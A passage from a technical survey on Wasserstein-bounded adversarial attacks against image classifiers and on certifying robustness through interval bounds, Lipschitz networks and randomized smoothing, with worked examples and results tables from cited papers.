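$$\Pi^{(t+1)} = (1 - \eta_t)\,\Pi^{(t)} + \eta_t\,\hat\Pi, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{t+1}$$

Any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed, so the attack never leaves the ball.

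Finding $\hat\Pi$ is the difficult step. For a given multiplier on the transport cost, each pixel should send all its mass to the destination with the best balance of loss and transport cost, but this rule can fail when destinations tie. Wu and colleagues give an example with two pixels, where all the mass starts on one and the bound allows half of it to move. At the correct multiplier, moving and staying are equally good, so the rule does not specify that exactly half should move. A tiny rounding error can then move all the mass, at twice the permitted transport cost. They break such ties with an entropy term, which makes each round slightly approximate.

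| Method | Cost per inner iteration | With a k × k window | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | n² | nk² | no |
| Constrained Sinkhorn | n² | nk² | no |
| Dual projection | n² log n | nk² log k | yes |
| Frank-Wolfe | n² | nk² | no, but the error is small |

These are growth rates, and running times can rank differently. On one graphics card, an inner iteration of dual projection was five to seven times faster than one of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, despite the extra logarithm in its growth rate. Projected Sinkhorn solves a nonlinear equation for every pixel, whereas dual projection mostly sorts and compares. The Frank-Wolfe step was two to three times faster than dual projection. On a different card, projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster than dual projection on ImageNet, so the ranking depends on the hardware.

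The gain in strength was much larger than the gain in speed. At a radius of 0.005 on CIFAR-10, projected Sinkhorn left an undefended residual network at 65.6% accuracy, while dual projection left it at 3.4% and Frank-Wolfe at 3.7%. Wong and colleagues had achieved similar results at a radius 20 times larger. Wu and colleagues also attacked the first 100 validation images of ImageNet, on which a standard network scored 72%. At the same radius, projected Sinkhorn reduced this to 38.1% and dual projection to 7%.

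### Signs of a weak attack

Several of these experiments show how to tell a weak attack from a robust classifier, often without a stronger attack to compare against.

Wu and colleagues tested projection methods directly on problems with known answers. They generated two random inputs at a distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. A correct projection lands on the edge of the ball, at a distance of exactly 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn returned points at 0.267, 0.402 and 0.437 with successively smaller entropy weights, and failed numerically when the weight was reduced further. They then enlarged the ball to a radius of 1, so that it already contained the input being projected. A correct projection would have left that input unchanged, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to distances between 0.356 and 0.555. Dual projection and Frank-Wolfe gave the right answer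 to three decimal places in both tests.

A defender can also check how far the attacked images are from the originals. At a permitted radius of 0.5 on MNIST, projected Sinkhorn produced images at an average distance of 0.11, about a fifth of what was allowed, compared with 0.44 for dual projection. An attack may use little of the permitted distance because it succeeds early and stops, but when most attempts have failed, a weak attack is the more likely explanation.

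Attacked accuracy should also be fairly insensitive to the attack's internal settings. For the CIFAR-10 network above, attacked accuracy at a radius of 0.005 was 85.7% with the entropy weight that Wong and colleagues published, 1/3000. Reducing the weight to 1/10000 lowered it to 65.6%. The network and radius were unchanged, so the 20-point difference came entirely from the attack.

Small steps normally make PGD slow but precise. With projected Sinkhorn, they achieved almost nothing, because each projection pulled the image back towards the centre of the ball by more than the step had gained. Only very large steps made progress, which probably explains much of the improvement Hu and colleagues obtained by enlarging the steps while keeping an entropy-based projection.

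Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations followed the outlines of objects in the image, and they attributed this to the Wasserstein metric. Wu and colleagues traced it to the entropy term, which favours spreading each pixel's mass evenly among its neighbours. These exchanges cancel in flat areas and leave a visible change only at edges. Their own attacks moved mass at a small number of pixels and showed no such outlines until they increased the entropy weight.

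Finally, accuracy under a sound attack cannot rise with the radius, because a larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. Yet under Wu and colleagues' Frank-Wolfe attack, the measured accuracy of one classifier, the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained, rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. The attack's final step, which repairs pixels outside the permitted range, caused the rise because it worked badly with this attack on this network. A tester who sees such a rise should use the lower figure for all larger radii.

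### Adversarial training

All three papers trained classifiers on their own attacks. Wong and colleagues increased the radius during each attack because they worried that a classifier trained at one radius might fail just beyond it. On MNIST, they started at a radius of 0.1 and multiplied it by 1.4 every five rounds, up to about 2.1. They stopped at the first image that fooled the classifier, or after 50 rounds, and trained on the result. On CIFAR-10, the radius grew from 0.01 to 0.38. The trained classifiers' accuracy on clean images was 96.95% on MNIST and 80.69% on CIFAR-10. Under projected Sinkhorn at a radius of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 76%, compared with 3% without adversarial training.

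Wu and colleagues trained classifiers with Frank-Wolfe at a fixed radius, which was 0.3 with at most 40 rounds on MNIST and 0.005 with at most 30 rounds on CIFAR-10. They then attacked these classifiers, those released by Wong and colleagues, and undefended ones. The table gives percentage accuracies under dual projection.

| MNIST classifier | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
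| Undefended | 98.9 | 63.4 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained by Wong and colleagues | 97.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trained by Wu and colleagues | 95.8 | 92.6 | 87.8 | 80.2 | 70.7 | 59.7 |

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.8 | 30.3 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Trained by Wong and colleagues | 81.7 | 72.5 | 64.4 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
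| Trained by Wu and colleagues | 82.6 | 76.8 | 71.8 | 67.0 | 62.0 | 56.8 |

On MNIST, adversarial training with projected Sinkhorn, the weaker attack, left a classifier less robust to dual projection than no adversarial training. At a radius of 0.1, the classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained scored 95% under projected Sinkhorn but 1.1% under dual projection, where the undefended classifier scored 63.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training overfitted to projected Sinkhorn, which resembles what Mądry and colleagues saw when they trained on one-step FGSM attacks. A plausible reason is that projected Sinkhorn makes diffuse changes, so the training did not include the concentrated changes that an exact attack tends to make.

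On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training did help, raising accuracy at a radius of 0.005 from 3.4% to 42.2%. Training on the stronger attack added another 14.6 points with almost the same clean accuracy. Still, the classifier that had scored 76% at a radius of 0.1 under projected Sinkhorn scored barely half that at a radius of 0.005.

Training on the stronger attack also has limits. When Wu and colleagues tried radii of 0.4 and 0.5 on MNIST, training collapsed. Their CIFAR-10 classifier lost about 12 points of clean accuracy to gain robustness at a radius of only 0.005.

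Hu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10, loosening the projection tolerances to save time. They increased the radius exponentially from 0.1 to 10 but do not say whether these values are scaled by the pixel count. The classifiers score 92.8% and 84.4% on clean images, and they performed as follows under Hu and colleagues' own attack.

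| Scaled radius | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81 | 67 | 41 | 14 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

These numbers are much higher than the 39% and 20% that Wong and colleagues' classifiers scored under this attack at a scaled radius of 100. But dual projection may be a stronger attack than Hu and colleagues'. On Wong and colleagues' MNIST classifier, Hu and colleagues' attack left 39% accuracy at a radius of about 0.13, while dual projection left 1.1% at 0.1. The papers introducing the two attacks don't report testing them on each other's trained classifiers, so the 81% in the table could fall considerably under dual projection.

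### The plateau at 43%

The CIFAR-10 row in the last table is suspicious because accuracy stays at 43% while the attacker's budget grows eightfold, from 200 to 1600. Constant accuracy is logically possible, unlike rising accuracy, but it would mean that 43% of the images resist every change in the larger ball and that all the others are already vulnerable in the smaller one. The MNIST classifier's accuracy falls to almost zero as the radius grows, as expected.

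Ordinary blur gives a reason to doubt the flat line. If the pixel count for CIFAR-10 is 1,024, one per position, a scaled radius of 1600 is about 1.6. A blur with a kernel five pixels wide has the same average distance, and the classifier that Hu and colleagues trained scored only 35.1% on blurred images, below its 43% under attack. An attack that searches for the worst image in the ball should fool the classifier more often than a blur, which does not search. The comparison suggests that the attack is missing images that would fool the classifier, but it is not conclusive, because 1.6 is an average and some of the blurred images must lie outside the ball.

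Step size does not seem to be the problem. Hu and colleagues repeated the attack with steps from 0.02 to 0.08, and the plateau stayed between 42% and 44%. They could not test larger steps because these caused numerical errors.

Local transport plans could cause such a floor in accuracy, because a window limits how far mass can travel. Wong and colleagues found a similar floor when they used a 3 × 3 window to attack an MNIST classifier that was provably robust to small L-infinity changes. Accuracy stopped falling at 41%, at a radius of 1.83. Mass in a 3 × 3 window can move at most 1.41 pixels, to a diagonal neighbour, so even moving all of it that far would not use up a radius of 1.83. Windows of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 gave similar results to each other, with no such floor.

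The same explanation does not fit the CIFAR-10 plateau well. Hu and colleagues do not state the window for this experiment, but they built on the earlier method and discuss a 5 × 5 window as its limitation. Such a window lets mass travel up to 2.83 pixels. Hu and colleagues sum the radius over three colour channels, so an attacker could use up a radius of 1.6 by moving roughly half of each channel's mass by one pixel. The set of images the attacker can reach therefore keeps growing well past the point where accuracy stops falling. The same attack reduced Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier to 9% at a scaled radius of 200 and to zero at 1000. If the window made large budgets useless, it should have protected that classifier too.

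The likelier explanation is gradient masking, in which training leaves a classifier with gradients that misdirect the attack even though misclassified images remain nearby. An attacker could test for this by starting from blurred images or images that fool another classifier, using a gradient-free search, or running dual projection. Rerunning the attack with a wider window would settle the question about local plans. Hu and colleagues report none of these tests. Until someone runs them, the 43% is best read as a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform at the larger radii.

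### Work since 2020

Later research on pixel-mass attacks seems sparse. In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) proposed a PGD attack that represents a change to an image by the flows of mass between neighbouring pixels, which takes only 1,512 numbers for an MNIST image. Under the L1 ground cost, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest L1 norm of any set of flows that produces the change, so the attacker can work with a simple norm bound. They report that this greatly reduces the computation. Total mass stays constant automatically, but the attack still has to rule out sets of flows that would leave some pixel with a negative value, as most would.

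Other papers changed the threat model. *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) compares images by the patches they contain, and *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies a Wasserstein-bounded PGD attack to signals. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) bounds the average change over a whole test set, as Sinha and colleagues did. A full transport calculation over the test set required too much computation, so its attack pairs each image with its own altered copy and projects by shrinking all the changes by a common factor. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) builds a training method on this kind of attack, aimed at fine-tuning networks that are already trained.

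Some defences aim for robustness to several threat models without training on each. Jin and Rinard (2020) added a penalty that keeps a network's output and its set of active units similar under large random changes to the input. According to *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), this gave robustness to L-infinity, L2 and Wasserstein attacks without adversarial training. Wong and colleagues had already seen some transfer between threat models when the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with provable L-infinity robustness fell only from 66% to 61% under projected Sinkhorn at a radius of 0.1. That attack later proved to be weak, so the small drop is poor evidence of robustness to Wasserstein changes.

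Broad benchmarks have not filled the gap. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It names norm-bounded, spatial and colour changes among these types, but not Wasserstein-bounded ones. All 16 models did worse than random guessing against the attack that was most effective on them. Dual projection may still be the strongest published attack for Wasserstein bounds on single images, and evaluating a defence only against projected Sinkhorn is not a serious test of its robustness.

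## Computing a certificate for norm-bounded attacks

Raising the lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy requires a proof, since a stronger attack can only lower the upper bound. The two main methods of proof are deterministic verification and randomized smoothing. Deterministic verification calculates what a given network can output while its input varies within the allowed set. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which the noise keeps stable when the input changes slightly. The L1 version matters most for Wasserstein bounds because Levine and Feizi based their certificate on it. They add the noise in the flow domain, which represents an image by the flows of mass between neighbouring pixels.

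### Interval bounds

A neural network alternates between weighted sums and a simple function applied to each sum. The most common such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The following network has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 6$$

The output $m$ is the score of class A minus the score of class B, so the network chooses A when $m$ is positive. At the input (6, 4), the hidden neurons equal 10 and 1, and $m$ is 3. An L-infinity attacker with a radius of 1 can move each input up or down by up to 1. A certificate has to show that $m$ stays positive for every such change.

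Interval bound propagation carries a range for each number through the network, one layer at a time.

1. Inputs. $x_1$ lies between 5 and 7, and $x_2$ between 3 and 5.
2. First neuron. The sum lies between 5 + 3 = 8 and 7 + 5 = 12. It is always positive, so ReLU leaves it alone.
3. Second neuron. The sum lies between 5 − 5 − 1 = −1 and 7 − 3 − 1 = 3. ReLU narrows this to the range from 0 to 3.
4. Output. The lowest possible $m$ is 8 − 3 − 6 = −1, and the highest is 12 − 0 − 6 = 6.

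The range for $m$ extends below zero, so the method gives no certificate. However, no attacker could reach −1, because the first neuron equals 8 only if $x_1$ is 5, and the second equals 3 only if $x_1$ is 7. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs, and this error can grow with every layer. The method does take little more computation than running the network normally.

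### Linear relaxation and exact search

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The first neuron is easy, because it always equals $x_1 + x_2$. The second may be on or off, so its graph has a bend. The method replaces the bent graph with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range from −1 to 3:

$$h_2 \le 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Substituting this into the output gives

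$$m \ge (x_1 + x_2) - 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2) - 6 = 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 6$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.5, at $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 3$. This is above zero, so the network provably classifies every allowed input as A.

Exact search treats the two states of the second neuron as separate cases. If the neuron is on, $m$ equals $2x_2 - 5$, which is at least 1. If it is off, $x_1$ is at most $x_2 + 1$ and $m$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 6$, which is at least 3. The true minimum is therefore 1, which linear relaxation underestimated by 0.5. Every uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵. Practical solvers rule out most cases early, but sometimes too many remain to check.

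Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (hidden values), and had worked at that size only when training limited what the networks could learn. Relaxation and layer-by-layer methods handled larger networks, but not ones good enough for ImageNet, and they needed extensive customisation for each new architecture. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev still describe deterministic methods as scaling poorly to large models.

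### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant $K$ limits the change in an output $m$ to at most $K$ times the size of the input change. An attacker therefore needs an input change of at least $m/K$ to bring $m$ to zero, so $m/K$ is a certified radius. With more than two classes, the certificate uses the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the top class's score minus the next highest score. If we know only that each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $c$, the top score could fall while another rises, so a margin of $d$ gives a certified radius of $d/(2c)$.

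The exact constant of a whole network is hard to compute, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. In the small network, each of the two linear layers has a constant of 2 in the L-infinity norm, and ReLU has a constant of 1. The product is 4, so the certified radius is 3/4 = 0.75. The true radius is 1.5, because $m$ first reaches zero when $x_2$ falls to 2.5. The product is too large because no single input change is the worst case for both layers.

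| Method | Lower bound on m at radius 1 | Largest L-infinity radius proved | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | 0.75 | slightly more than a normal run |
| Product of Lipschitz constants | −1 | 0.75 | one normal run, once K is known |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5 | 1.17 | more, as it tracks dependence on the inputs |
| Exact search | 1 | 1.5 | can double with each uncertain neuron |

In the L2 norm, the same product gives the exact radius. Each layer has a constant of √2, so $K = 2$ and the radius is 1.5. The nearest input that brings $m$ to zero, (6, 2.5), is also 1.5 away. The first layer stretches every change to the input by the same factor because its weight vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular and equally long.

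Many recent Lipschitz networks therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its L2 length. Each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does any stack of them. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training has required a lot of computation, and most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which they approximate with a few terms of a series. Once per pass through the training data, they replace the matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

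They also prove that a single-channel convolution, the sliding filter that many image classifiers use, preserves L2 distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. Their proof assumes that the filter wraps around the image's edges. They use plain shifts instead of convolutions.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that once such a network is trained, computing a certificate takes a single forward pass. However, the restrictions limit what the network can learn during training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson note that earlier Lipschitz models often underfitted even small datasets.

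### Smoothing with Laplace noise

Randomized smoothing needs no information about the network's weights. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier outputs class $c$ on a noisy copy of $x$. The smoothed classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. With Laplace noise of scale $b$, each input value receives an independent random number, and the density of a noisy copy $z$ is proportional to

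$$e^{-\|z - x\|_1 / b}$$

The certificate follows in three steps.

1. The attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, with an L1 size of $\rho$. The L1 distance from the input to any point $z$ changes by at most $\rho$, so the density at $z$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho/b}$.
2. $p_c$ is the total density over the region that the base classifier assigns to class $c$. It therefore also changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho/b}$, however irregular that region is.
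3. In the worst case, the top class falls from $p_A$ to $e^{-\rho/b} p_A$ while the runner-up rises from $p_B$ to $e^{\rho/b} p_B$. The top class keeps its lead if

$$p_A \ge e^{2\rho/b}\, p_B$$

The certified radius is therefore $\frac{b}{2}\ln(p_A/p_B)$. According to Cohen and colleagues, Lecuyer and colleagues first proved such a guarantee, using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without exposing individuals. Levine and Feizi write the exponent as $2\sqrt{2}\rho/\sigma$, which is equivalent if $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation, $\sqrt{2}\,b$.

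A defender usually has a bound only on the top probability $p$ and has to assume that the runner-up gets all the rest. The condition then gives $\frac{b}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, but a more careful argument does better. The combined probability of all other classes starts at $1-p$ and can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\rho/b}$. As long as it stays below one half, the top class has a majority:

$$e^{\rho/b}(1-p) < \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho < -b \ln\big(2(1-p)\big)$$

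*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) credits this bound to Teng, Lee and Yuan and shows that it is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from $p$ alone. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the same expression through optimisation. The ratio condition assumes that the top class loses as much probability as possible while the runner-up gains as much as possible, but both cannot happen in full because the probabilities must add up to 1. For $p$ close to 1, the tighter bound is almost twice as large. The ratio condition still helps when the defender has a separate bound on the runner-up. For example, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, it certifies a radius of $0.69b$ even though the top class has no majority.

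### Gaussian and uniform noise

The density-ratio argument fails for Gaussian noise, because the ratio between two shifted Gaussians grows without limit in the tails. Cohen and colleagues instead looked for the least stable base classifier that still gives the top class a probability of $p$. With two classes, it is one that divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's shift. A shift of L2 size $\|\delta\|_2$ then lowers the top class's probability to

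$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With separate bounds on the two leading classes, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

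This bound is also tight, because for any larger shift some base classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

Uniform noise, which adds a number between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ to each input value, gives a simpler L1 radius of $2\lambda(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The table compares L1 radii for noise with a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian radii also hold for L2.

| Top probability p | Laplace, ratio condition | Laplace, tight | Gaussian | Uniform |
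|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 1.62 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 2.44 | 4.39 | 3.09 | 1.73 |

Laplace noise gives the largest radii when the base classifier is almost always right under noise, and uniform noise gives the largest radii when the classifier is right only most of the time. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, uniform noise did better overall. At an L1 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, uniform noise certified 49% of images, compared with 40% for Laplace noise.

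Yang and colleagues prove that, whatever the noise, smoothing based only on class probabilities cannot certify useful accuracy at L-infinity radii above the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. A Gaussian certificate with an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an L-infinity radius of about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, but only a third of one level on a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

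### From votes to a certificate

For a neural network, nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has three steps.

1. Guess the class. The defender runs the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and picks the class with the most votes.
2. Bound its probability. The defender draws many fresh noisy copies, 100,000 in their experiments, counts the votes for that class, and calculates a lower confidence bound on $p$.
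3. Certify or abstain. If the bound is above one half, the defender puts it into the radius formula. Otherwise the procedure returns no certificate.

The second step needs fresh copies because the class that won the first vote may have won partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would make the bound too high. The error rate $\alpha$ is the chance, for each input, that the confidence bound exceeds the true probability. Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.1%, and Levine and Feizi set it to 5%. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies for the guess and 10,000 for the bound.

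Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. Prediction alone needs far fewer noisy copies of the image, and with 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier's true majority class, but a prediction from a small sample can abstain when the vote is close. An attacker can therefore stay within the certified radius and often make the deployed system abstain by pushing the top class's probability down to just above one half, even though the true majority class has not changed.

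### The limit set by sampling

Even a perfect vote leaves some doubt about $p$. If the true probability is $p$, then $n$ independent votes all agree on that class with probability $p^n$. The lower confidence bound is the value at which this probability equals the permitted error rate:

$$p^n = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \alpha^{1/n}$$

This limits the radius, however stable the classifier really is.

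| Unanimous votes | Error rate | Bound on p | Laplace L1 radius, tight | Gaussian L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.970 | 2.83b | 1.89σ |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.9997 | 7.42b | 3.43σ |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.99993 | 8.89b | 3.81σ |

For Laplace noise, the maximum is close to $b\ln\big(n / (2\ln(1/\alpha))\big)$, so using 100 times as many votes adds only about $4.6b$. The ratio condition is stricter and gives at most $4.06b$ with 10,000 votes at the 5% level.

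The limit also helps check published results. Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet experiments lists 19% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 2.0 with a noise level of 0.50. With 100,000 votes and an error rate of 0.1%, that noise level can certify a radius of at most 1.91, so the listed noise level is probably a misprint.

Adding more noise raises the maximum radius proportionally, but it also makes the image harder for the base classifier to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images, which helps but does not remove the trade-off.

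### Smoothing without sampling

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) removed the sampling error by replacing added noise with random thresholds. For each pixel value between 0 and 1, the method draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$. If the threshold is below 1, it splits the range into two parts, and the method replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. Otherwise, the pixel value becomes 0.5 and carries no information.

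Suppose an attacker changes a pixel from 0.30 to 0.34, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.70, both values become 0.35 and the change disappears. The two values give different results only if the threshold falls between them, which has a probability of 0.04. In general, a change of $|\delta_i|$ at one pixel gets through with probability $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$. The probability that any part of the change gets through is at most the sum over all pixels:

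$$\Pr[\text{the base classifier's input changes}] \le \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}$$

No class probability can change by more than this amount. The smoothed classifier therefore has a Lipschitz constant of $1/(2\lambda)$, and the certified radius is $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$.

This sum is a valid upper limit even if the thresholds depend on each other, so a single random number can set all of them, with a fixed offset for each pixel. Image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so only $2\lambda \times 255$ values of the random number matter. The defender runs the base classifier once for each value and gets the exact class probabilities. At the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, this takes about 3,100 runs instead of 100,000, and the time per CIFAR-10 image falls from 13.44 to 0.41 seconds.

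The same shortcut does not work with added uniform noise. Levine and Feizi give a two-pixel example in which the base classifier checks whether the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. If both pixels receive the same noise, the noise cancels out. Changing the input from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), an L1 change of 0.4, then moves the class probability from 1 to 0, but the certificate is valid only if the probability moves by at most 0.4.

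Removing the sampling error also raised certified accuracy. The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10 without extra training data. The Laplace figures come from Yang and colleagues and the others from Levine and Feizi.

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, tight bound | 61 | 39 | 16 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 71 | 60 | 47 | 27 |
| Deterministic thresholds | 72 | 63 | 51 | 36 |

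Each figure is the best result across many noise levels, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The deterministic classifier that certifies 36% of images at a radius of 4.0 is 55% accurate on clean images, while the one that certifies 72% at 0.5 is 81.5% accurate. Part of the gain at large radii comes from how the method represents the noise. Added noise spreads uninformative pixels over a wide range of values, while the thresholds set them all to 0.5, which the base classifier can easily learn to ignore.

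### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

Cohen and colleagues reported the first strong results on ImageNet in 2019. Their smoothed classifiers certified 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Accuracy without an attack fell from 67% to 57% to 44% across these radii, because certifying larger radii required more noise.

Much of the later progress with Gaussian smoothing came from better base classifiers. In denoised smoothing, a separate model removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because it applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser and classifier combined. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, work especially well as denoisers. They are less reliable at high noise levels, where their mistakes produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on.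 *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these mistakes. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.25 to 92.0%, from 89.8% for the best earlier result in the paper's comparison.

Sun and colleagues addressed the noise trade-off by choosing a noise level for each image. The usual proof assumes a fixed level, but an attacker who changes the image could also change the level chosen for it. They show that the proof still works if the level stays constant around the image. To guarantee this, they choose the level with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the error rates are added together.

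On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% relative to earlier methods with adaptive noise at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the reported gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The second classifier adds about 60% to the computation at prediction time.

Deterministic methods can also certify networks on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at an L2 radius of 1, and their results were still improving as the networks grew. For L-infinity bounds, where smoothing is weak, certified training of ordinary networks remains the better option on small images, as in the CIFAR-10 results of Melis and colleagues.

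The largest recent claim is for L1, the norm on which the Wasserstein certificate depends. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 60.4% and 7.1% for sampling with the tight Laplace bound. On ImageNet, it reports 70.5% and 48.1% for its method.

These numbers need independent confirmation. The tight bound is already the largest radius that the top probability can justify, so a tenfold gain at a radius of 3.0 must come from higher estimates of that probability or from assumptions about the network. The new method calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network around the input, then fits a standard distribution to the result. The paper describes the certification as statistically sound, but the network can behave differently from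 its linear approximation, especially under large noise. The radii are therefore unproven estimates unless the method also bounds the approximation error.

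## Computing a certificate for Wasserstein-bounded attacks

A certificate for L1 changes also gives a certificate for Wasserstein changes, without any new computation. The L1 size of a change is at most twice its Wasserstein distance, so a prediction with a certified L1 radius of $R$ cannot change within a Wasserstein radius of $R/2$. This bound holds for both the L1 and the L2 ground cost.

With Laplace noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel, and a lower bound $p$ on the top class's share of the vote, this indirect route gives a certified Wasserstein radius of

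$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{4\sqrt{2}} \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The indirect route covers more attacks than it needs to. To cover an attacker who can move 1% of the mass by one pixel, it must cover every L1 change of size 0.02, including moving that 1% from one corner of the image to the other. The certified radius is smaller because the classifier must also tolerate these long moves, which the Wasserstein bound excludes.

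Deterministic verification seemed no better at first. Wong and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that most such methods begin with a range for each pixel, and that these ranges are useless for a Wasserstein ball. Suppose an image's mass is spread evenly over 100 pixels, with 1% in each. With a radius of 0.01, an attacker can move all the mass from any one pixel to its neighbour. Every pixel's range therefore starts at zero, and a method that uses only these ranges has to allow for all 100 pixels being empty at once. Wong and colleagues called this a fundamental obstacle to provable defences. Later that year, Levine and Feizi avoided it by describing changes to an image in terms of the mass moved between neighbouring pixels.

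### Changes as flows

A flow $\delta$ has one number for each pair of neighbouring pixels. For a horizontal pair, a positive number means that mass moves right and a negative one that it moves left. Vertical pairs work the same way, with positive meaning down. The new value of a pixel is its old value, plus what arrives from above and from the left, minus what leaves downwards and to the right:

$$\Delta(x,\delta)_{i,j} = x_{i,j} + \delta^{\text{vert}}_{i-1,j} - \delta^{\text{vert}}_{i,j} + \delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j-1} - \delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j}$$

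No mass flows across the edge of the image, and each number in the flow is added to one pixel and subtracted from another, so the total mass never changes. Applying two flows in sequence has the same effect as applying their sum, and the certificate depends on this property.

Several flows can produce the same change, such as when an attacker moves 0.1 of the mass from the top left to the bottom right of a two-by-two-pixel image.

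| Flow | Top pair, rightwards | Right pair, downwards | Left pair, downwards | Bottom pair, rightwards | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, then down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
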